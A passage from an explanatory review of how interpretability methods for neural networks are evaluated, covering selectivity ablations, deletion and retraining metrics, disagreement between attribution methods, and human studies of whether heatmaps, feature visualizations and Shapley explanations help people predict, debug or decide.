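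For a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy close to the original 51.6%. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal level. Even small rewards for selectivity lowered accuracy, and a large reward reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%.

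A network might get around the penalty by spreading a cat detector over several units, so that no single unit looks selective but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these generally became less selective too. In the last two layers they examined, however, the most selective sums stayed about as selective as before, presumably because the network has to separate the classes somewhere before the output.

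These experiments refute the claim that image classifiers need class-selective units to work well, but ordinary networks may use the selective units they have. To find out whether they do, researchers still have to intervene on those networks and deal with the difficulties of ablation.

Selectivity may also matter for things other than final accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports evidence that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to deliberate attacks but less robust to ordinary image damage.

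### The reply from curve detectors

Class selectivity is also a narrow definition of meaning. A unit that detects curves may have a low selectivity index because it responds to cats, wheels and coffee cups, but its meaning could still be clear. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied such units in the image network InceptionV1. In their 2020 article *Zoom In*, they argued that networks contain understandable features, and that researchers can trace the connections between them, which they called circuits.

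Researchers studying curve detectors in a neural network used several other methods alongside feature visualization. They checked which photographs activated the units and tested whether artificial curves did too. As they rotated a curve, one unit's response weakened and the response of the next unit, which was tuned to a slightly different angle, grew stronger. They examined the weights to see how earlier line detectors combined into curve detectors, and how later units used the curves to build shapes such as circles. Finally, they set the weights of a small network by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got units that behaved much like the learned ones.

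These checks are a strong reply to the criticism that research on single units relies on pictures. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* lists the circuits work among studies whose claims rest only on visualization or other qualitative evidence, which seems unfair. Any of these checks could have failed, and building the circuit by hand is an especially demanding one because it tests whether the explanation is good enough to reproduce the behavior.

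The reply also has limits. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the units might occasionally respond to something else. They also picked units that seemed unusually easy to understand, so success with curves doesn't show how much of the network they could explain this way. Other units are much messier, like the one that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Evidence about what a unit detects also doesn't show that it matters more than units nobody can describe.

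Researchers have since focused less on single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports that several larger language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction, a weighted combination of many units, and that intervening on this direction changed the models' behavior. This fits both earlier results on sentiment. A network can represent sentiment in a simple way that affects what it writes, as Radford and colleagues believed, while spreading it over many units, as Donnelly and Roegiest found. Sparse autoencoders are also designed to find such directions. It is still unclear whether the directions people can describe are the ones that affect a network's behavior most.

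## Do numerical scores solve the problem?

Scoring explanations with a program avoids some of the problems of judging them by eye. The program gives the same result whatever the researcher hopes to see, and it can process thousands of images instead of a few attractive examples. It also costs little to run, which helps explain why Moshkovitz and colleagues found many more papers with faithfulness tests than with user studies. But every score depends on its own assumptions, and if nobody checks them, the score can mislead as badly as a picture.

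### Deleting and inserting parts of the input

A common way to test a heatmap is to remove the parts of the input that it ranks highest and see what happens to the output. In the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, a program removes pixels in order of importance and records the classifier's score as it goes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) writes the score after k deletions as

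Deletion⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(x with xᵢ = x₀ for every i in u),

where u is the set of the k most important pixels and x₀ is a baseline value, such as black, that stands for "removed". These scores form a curve, and the area under it is the result of the test. If the heatmap has found the pixels that matter, the curve drops early, so a small area is good. The insertion test works in the opposite direction. It starts from the baseline image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

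The choice of baseline can determine the result. For example, suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b + c and all three inputs are 1, so the output is 6. One explanation ranks the inputs a, b, c, and another ranks them b, c, a. The table shows the output before any deletion and after each one, along with the mean of these outputs, which is used in place of the area under the curve.

| What "remove" means | Deleting a, b, c | Deleting b, c, a | Winner |
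|---|---|---|---|
| Set the input to 0 | 6, 3, 1, 0 (mean 2.5) | 6, 4, 3, 0 (mean 3.25) | a, b, c |
| Set the input to its usual value, which is 1 for a and 0 for b and c | 6, 6, 4, 3 (mean 4.75) | 6, 4, 3, 3 (mean 4.0) | b, c, a |

The model and the explanations are the same in both rows. Either baseline is defensible, since one compares each input with nothing and the other compares it with a typical case. If a researcher reports only the winner, readers can't see how the choice of baseline affected the result.

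The same thing happens with photographs. Painting a black cat's ears black changes the image very little, so a heatmap that correctly highlights them may score badly. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses blurred images as the baseline because blacked-out ones look too unlike ordinary photographs. It also calls looking at the heatmaps the gold standard and warns that such metrics should never replace it, so researchers still rely on the judgment that the metrics were supposed to improve on.

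### Retraining the network

A photograph with thousands of missing pixels is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The classifier's score may therefore fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, even though the first network couldn't use it.

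One solution is to retrain the network each time pixels are removed, a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Researchers compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, using a ranking that put the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

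Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three large collections of photographs. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine heatmaps from several noisy copies of each image, did far better.

However, the heatmaps explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose the original network recognizes cats by the rug, and a faithful heatmap highlights the rug. Once the rug is removed, the new network can learn to recognize the cats themselves, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem of redundant features and removed pixels in several stages, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. In the rug example, though, that would happen only after the cat had been removed too.

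Retraining also favors heatmaps that highlight one solid region over those that highlight scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph, neither of which used information from a network. The retrained network was 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the neighboring pixels, but a rectangle can hide the bird's whole head.

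Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of several established methods, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring uses only the finished heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant meant to correct other weaknesses of ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported that smoothing its own heatmaps made them perform as well as those of two competing methods that produce smoother heatmaps.

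Some of these improvements were small, and blurring might make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise. But the rectangles contained no information about the network, so a good ROAR result can come from the shape of the deleted area alone.

### Comparing the heatmap with a known answer

Other metrics leave the image intact and compare the heatmap with a region that is supposed to be correct, usually a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap passes if its brightest point is inside the box. Intersection over union also takes the size of the highlighted area H into account. If B is the box, then

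IoU = area(H ∩ B) / area(H ∪ B).

If the heatmap highlights 30 squares of a grid, the box covers 40, and they have 20 in common, the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. A stricter test, called weakly supervised localization, draws a box around the highlighted area and counts the heatmap as correct if the two boxes have an IoU above 0.5.

These scores are precise, but they compare the heatmap with a box that a person drew around the cat, and the network may have used something else. If it relied on the rug, a heatmap that correctly highlights the rug will score poorly. *AttributionLab* (2023) relates this problem to confirmation bias, and *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) includes the use of human annotations as the correct answer among its logic traps. Overlap with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility, even when a paper presents it as evidence of faithfulness.

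Researchers can avoid this by planting the correct answer in the data. One experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Nothing else in the text could reveal the label, so a network that got over 97% right must have used the articles. A faithful explanation should have given the articles nearly all the weight. The network's attention gave them 8.6%, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

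This is stronger evidence than a low correlation with gradients that attention should not be read as an explanation, because here the correct answer is known. But the task is artificial, and a method that finds a planted word may still fail on a network that combines hundreds of weak clues.

### Do the scores agree with one another?

If several metrics measure faithfulness, they should at least rank explanation methods in a similar order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with statistics that psychologists use to check whether their tests are reliable. They scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. One of their metrics was the average fall in the classifier's score during deletion,

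AOPC = ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩ / (L + 1), with k running from 1 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions, L is the total number of deletions, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. For the ranking a, b, c in the earlier example, with 0 as the baseline, this is (3 + 5 + 6)/4 = 3.5, which is the original output of 6 minus the mean of 2.5. A higher AOPC is therefore better. The other metric changed one pixel at a time and calculated the correlation between its importance and the fall in the score.

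Gradient × input had the best AOPC when the team replaced deleted pixels with the average color, but SHAP had the best when they used random colors. They also tried deleting the least important pixels first, where a good heatmap should make the score fall slowly. This reversed the ranking, and the edge detector came out best, although it doesn't use the network.

The rankings also changed from one photograph to the next. The team measured this with Krippendorff's α,

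α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how much the rankings for different photographs disagree and Dₑ is how much they would disagree by chance. A value of 1 means that every photograph gives the same ranking. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48. A method with the best average score may therefore do poorly on the photograph that a user cares about. They tested only one small network and stressed that their results show what can go wrong, not what always does. But the problem is not confined to that network, since Binder and colleagues also found two tests that ranked methods differently.

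### Do the methods agree?

Unreliable metrics matter more when explanation methods give different answers, and practitioners report that they often do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

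Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest is the overlap between two lists of the k most important features:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

If two explanations of a loan decision have three of their top five features in common, the agreement is 0.6. The team compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top words in the same positions. For the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple people. (The simple overlap looks better there, but that dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.)

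Some methods did agree. LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way of estimating SHAP values) had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when both scored large patches. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so both answers can be correct, as in the loan example. On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure the effect of a small change in a feature, while the other two come closer to measuring how much the feature contributed to the prediction.

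Users rarely have this explanation. When Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Users could in principle settle such conflicts with a faithfulness metric, but they would first have to choose a metric and a baseline.

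### Do better scores mean better understanding?

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might be a poor guide to whether people understand a model. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay people judge whether a classifier had labeled photographs correctly. For two heatmap methods, they checked whether people did better on photographs whose heatmaps overlapped more with the hand-drawn box. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on a wide range of ImageNet photographs. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dog breeds and for the other method on both kinds of photograph.

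Participants were often right even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognize it themselves. A better heatmap was therefore unlikely to help them much. The correlations are also across photographs within one method, so they don't show whether methods with higher average scores are more useful.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six methods with one another. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied photographs with a classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for new photographs without heatmaps. The team defined usefulness as

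utility = P(correct after training with heatmaps) / P(correct after training without them),

averaged over three rounds of training. In one task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. The utility of the six methods there ranged from 1.06 to 1.34.

Methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. In the third task, distinguishing two species of fox, no method helped.

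The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn where to look but not how the ears differ. A deletion test cannot detect this problem, because it only measures whether the highlighted region affects the classifier's output.

Six methods are too few to establish a negative relationship, and they also differed in how noisy their heatmaps looked. The result is better evidence against using deletion scores to predict usefulness than against using them to measure faithfulness. Baer and colleagues describe a similar study by Kares and colleagues, in which the best of three methods depended on whether they were compared by people's ratings, people's performance on tasks or functional metrics.

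Baer and colleagues' wavy-curve experiment avoided the problem of comparing different methods, because the four groups' heatmaps differed only in correctness. The table shows how well each group predicted the AI's answers.

| Highlight in the right place | Participants | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
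| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People did clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 85%, they did an estimated 6.6 percentage points worse than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better, so the effect could be large or absent.

Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the team could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They took this to suggest a threshold below which further errors make little difference. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

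Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly. In the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, no one predicted more than 75% correctly. Yet 40% of the people whose heatmaps were 70% correct, and 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct heatmaps. Only asking people whether they understood would have hidden much of the effect of incorrect heatmaps on their predictions.

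This is the clearest evidence that correctness matters to people, but it comes from an artificial task with a simple rule and no real model. Real heatmaps may be wrong in ways other than being shifted to one side. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading. The researchers defined correctness as overlap with a region they had planted, so nobody knows what difference in deletion scores would correspond to the step from 85% to 70%. The experiment therefore gives little support to a paper whose method beats its rivals by a few points.

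### Shapley values and the choice of background

Fraud analysts work with tables of data, for which Shapley values are a standard kind of explanation. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed. A model's features take the place of the people. If F is the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

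where the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their real values and the others take values from some background data. The formula considers every order in which the features could be revealed and averages how much the output changes when i is revealed.

The choice of background data, like the choice of baseline in a deletion test, determines what it means for a feature to be absent. For f = 3a + 2b + c with all inputs equal to 1, a background of zeros gives a, b and c attributions of 3, 2 and 1. If a is always 1 in the background data and b and c are always 0, the attributions are 0, 2 and 1.

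When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how the background values are drawn. Suppose a loan model uses only income, scaled so that the average is 0, and that savings always equal income. An applicant has 1 of each. The Shapley formula averages over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. If background values are drawn without regard to the feature already revealed, revealing savings never changes the output, so income gets 1 and savings get 0. If they must be consistent with that feature, revealing either one also reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets the full 1 and each averages ½. Both results are Shapley values, but the first describes the model, while the second reflects a pattern in the data.

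Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight such variants in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They calculated functional metrics for each, then showed the explanations to 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, which covered topics including card payments, loans and risks in pregnancy. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with an explanation listing the four most important features, and decided whether the case was risky.

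No variant reliably made these decisions more accurate than showing no explanation did, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Higher confidence is a bad sign when participants' decisions are no better, though it does not prove that they relied on the model more.

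The metrics did not predict what people thought of the explanations either. The variant with the best deletion score, which used a background of zeros, was the one participants were least likely to call clear. The variant with the best insertion score was the second least likely. In the analysis of individual cases, none of the metrics was positively related to clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

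The study's accuracy estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The team also used small networks to approximate the Shapley values quickly. For two of the three variants that raised confidence, the approximation identified the correct top feature only 53% and 63% of the time, so participants may have been responding to its errors as well as to the variants themselves. Clarity and confidence are also opinions, and there is no particular reason to expect a faithfulness metric to predict them.

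### Validating a metric against a task

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat a metric's usefulness as a hypothesis. Researchers would choose a specific task and test whether people perform it better when explanations score higher on the metric, instead of assuming that sparse or stable explanations are better. If performance improves, later researchers could use the metric as a substitute for that task. Moshkovitz and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for human studies but not to replace them. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already set a similar condition for functional metrics in 2017.

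For the animal shelter, a team could give staff heatmaps from ten methods and count how many wrong labels the staff catch with each. If staff catch more mistakes using methods with better deletion scores, the developer of an eleventh method could reasonably start by measuring its deletion score.

Such a study needs methods with widely different scores, because even the difference between 100% and 85% correctness was too small to give Baer and colleagues a clear answer with about 50 people in each group. It also needs a task on which explanations make a difference. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no clear effect of any variant on accuracy, so there was no difference for a metric to predict.

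A metric validated on one task may fail on another. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, plain gradients were among the least useful methods in the task with huskies and wolves but among the most useful for classifying leaves. A validated metric can also become unreliable once developers optimize for it, because they may find ways to raise the score that don't help anyone. Blurring, for example, could do this for ROAR. Researchers therefore need to repeat the human study from time to time.

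## Do explanations help people understand a model?

Researchers can also test directly whether explanations help people, instead of using metrics. In the main experiments, participants predicted what a model would do, picked out its mistakes, looked for faults in it or made decisions with its help. Explanations have helped with some versions of each task, but the benefits were often small, and in several experiments something simpler helped more.

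### Predicting a model's output

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, studied a model that answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The model had predictable quirks. For instance, it might name the main color of the whole picture when asked about the color of a small object. The researchers found that practice helped people learn to anticipate such answers, but explanations did not.

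*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question with 100 different photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Workers who had to predict the model's exact answer got 21% right after training without feedback and 51% after training with it. Others predicted only whether the model would answer correctly, and feedback raised their accuracy from 63% to 76%.

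The explanations were two kinds of heatmap and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The team spread its workers over many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit.

A small neural network given the question and a GradCAM heatmap predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and general features of the photograph. Although these networks had learned from far more examples than the workers did, the heatmaps seem to have contained some information about failures that people didn't manage to use.

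*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) did find a benefit from showing people heatmaps. The researchers asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results, and some also saw heatmaps for those examples. People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, and people without them 55.1%. The difference is about half a standard deviation, but it amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

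Participants did not predict the network's answers well, even with heatmaps. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four times by mistake. Someone who always predicted "yes" would therefore have scored 71%, though participants had no way of knowing this. They also expected the network to be correct on 67% of the photographs, when it was correct on only 43%. Heatmaps are little help when a network misses a cat, because there may be almost nothing to highlight and a heatmap can't show which feature was missing.

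Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students. These were LIME, simple rules under which the prediction rarely changes, a similar typical example, edits that would change the prediction, and a combination of all four. One model classified film reviews, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the models' outputs for the same inputs before and after seeing explanations. In some tests, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input.

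LIME improved people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11 percentage points on tabular data (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points), but by only 1 point on film reviews. This may be because every row of a table has the same columns, while the important words in one review may not appear in the next. Showing people typical examples improved their predictions about edited inputs by about 10 points but did not help with new inputs.

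No other method clearly helped, but the confidence intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points in each direction, so the experiment could have missed useful effects. The two positive results are also less certain than they look, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about one to come out positive by chance. Practice could also have contributed, since everyone saw explanations in the second round.

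The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would answer correctly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, the survey of 97 papers with human studies, found a similar gap. Explanations had mixed effects on people's understanding of a model when it was tested, but mostly positive effects on how well people felt they understood the model. In one of the experiments, participants became less sure of their understanding once they had to apply it.

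### Predicting what activates a unit

If feature visualizations show what a unit responds to, they should help people predict which photographs will activate it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more.

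In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, without any reference images. This is one of the largest benefits measured for an explanation method. But participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. They were also more confident with the photographs and almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than lay people.

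The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. The photographs outperformed feature visualizations even for units that the developers of feature visualization had chosen as especially easy to interpret.

Feature visualization might still help people distinguish between features that usually appear together. Photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, while an optimized image could show only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by making two copies of a photograph, covering a different part of each with a plain square, and asking participants which copy activated the unit more strongly.

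The main results come from five groups of 50 online participants. People without reference images chose correctly 60% of the time. Those with reference images chose correctly 66% to 68% of the time, and feature visualizations had no significant advantage over photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was easier to see would have scored 63%. The square had a fixed size and couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited everyone's scores. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored at most 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or expertise does not explain the result.

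*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the newer networks it tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. The study repeated the original task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. For all nine, photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did, and people scored around 80% with photographs.

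These scores also depended on how easy the task was. Participants chose between the two photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with photographs still near the extremes, at about the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with feature visualizations. People had apparently learned what a unit's strongest responses looked like, but much less about how it responded to other photographs. This matches the warnings by Geirhos and colleagues and by Bolukbasi and colleagues about judging a unit by its extremes.

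All three of these studies came from overlapping teams in Tübingen, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People who work with a classifier often need to know when to doubt it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The studies tested GradCAM heatmaps and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet, the bird classifier from *This Looks Like That*, compares patches with typical parts, or prototypes. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

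In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the correct label. The researchers hid the label names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Chose the correct label out of four when the model was right (chance is 25%) |
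|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With all four methods, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet, where they believed the right ones about 20 percentage points more often. With GradCAM, the difference was only 5 points.

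The last column, where GradCAM looks much better, covers only cases in which the model was right. When the model was wrong, participants with GradCAM heatmaps found the correct label only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When asked instead which label the model had predicted, they got 54% right even in cases where the model was wrong. So the heatmaps gave people some idea of which label the model had predicted, but not of whether that label was correct.

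The labels were hidden, so a group without explanations could only have guessed. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the results with chance. Beating chance shows that an explanation contains some information, but not that it would help someone who can also see the label "sparrow".

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions need inherently interpretable models. Prototype models are meant to be interpretable in this way, but their explanations work only if patches that the model scores as similar also look similar to people. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings was 0.06, or practically no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relationship with people's ratings.

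*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this was an unfair test, because people are unreliable at rating something as vague as similarity on a fine scale, and because participants didn't see the similarity scores, which are part of how the models reach a decision. This is a reasonable objection to treating the results as conclusive about prototypes. However, Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming. ProtoTree, for example, can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, and participants had to judge only the last two.

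Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with explanations, by 6 percentage points for low-risk uses and 11 points for high-risk ones.

### Finding faults in a model

Developers also use explanations to check whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. An early experiment by the inventors of LIME was encouraging. As Alqaraawi and colleagues describe it, the team deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing the explanations. Colin and colleagues also experimented with huskies and wolves, and found that heatmaps helped people predict the decisions of a classifier that relied on the background.

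In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of faults. They asked 54 people, most with experience in machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. Participants saw photographs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

Participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels and one with a randomized top layer, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Heatmaps seem to have mattered more when participants rated a model that had learned to recognize each breed by its background. With two of the three heatmap methods, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. Most participants said that the heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected. However, every participant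 saw heatmaps, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have rated the model without them. The photographs also had artificial backgrounds, and participants may have noticed that each breed always appeared in front of the same one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group that saw only predictions. They also warned some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, they tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses, and a method that shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

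| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods is effective when users don't know what to look for. That is right if "effective" means that people reject the model. But even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while the control group gave both the same median rating, so the explanations may have raised some doubts.

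The team also tested the explanations without participants, and the results help explain why a warning matters. They trained classifiers to rely on a text tag in the corner of an image. Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present, but someone who looked only at images without the tag would have had little chance of discovering the problem. The methods were poor at revealing a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

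Heatmaps could also raise false alarms. The researchers measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For gradient maps of dogs, the average similarity was 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a model that ignored it. The tests suggest that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, but users have to think of the right concept first.

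### Making better decisions

For many users, understanding a model matters mainly because it might help them make better decisions. The results here are more positive than for other tasks, at least by number of papers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists nine papers in which people who saw explanations did better than people who did not, and three in which at least one kind of explanation made no significant difference. (One paper is in both groups, because highlighting important words improved decisions but showing similar examples did not.)

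Several of the successes involved text, where highlighted words can direct readers to something they might have missed. In another, chess players benefited from written explanations that drew on knowledge of the game. In one experiment, explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'.

A count like this doesn't measure how large the benefits were, and researchers may find it easier to publish positive results. The papers date from about 2018 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about the explanations that current language models write. People can read these explanations easily, which could make them more helpful than a heatmap but could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

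Studies with professionals have been less encouraging. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter did not improve the analysts' decisions over showing them only the model's score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment with Shapley values had a similar result, although most of its participants were not fraud analysts.

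Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment on matching documents, designed as a simpler version of assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made people's decisions significantly worse, yet most participants thought the highlights were helpful. In one example, rising river levels were the detail that distinguished the right article from the others, but SHAP did not clearly highlight it.

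The researchers then highlighted passages in the candidate documents that resembled the text participants had to match. People did better with these highlights than with the standard explanations or the model's score alone. The highlights helped people notice relevant information in the documents but did not explain the model. This fits the argument by Hullman, Guo and Ustun that an explanation can improve decisions only if people would otherwise miss part of the input.

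### Do the null results count against the methods?

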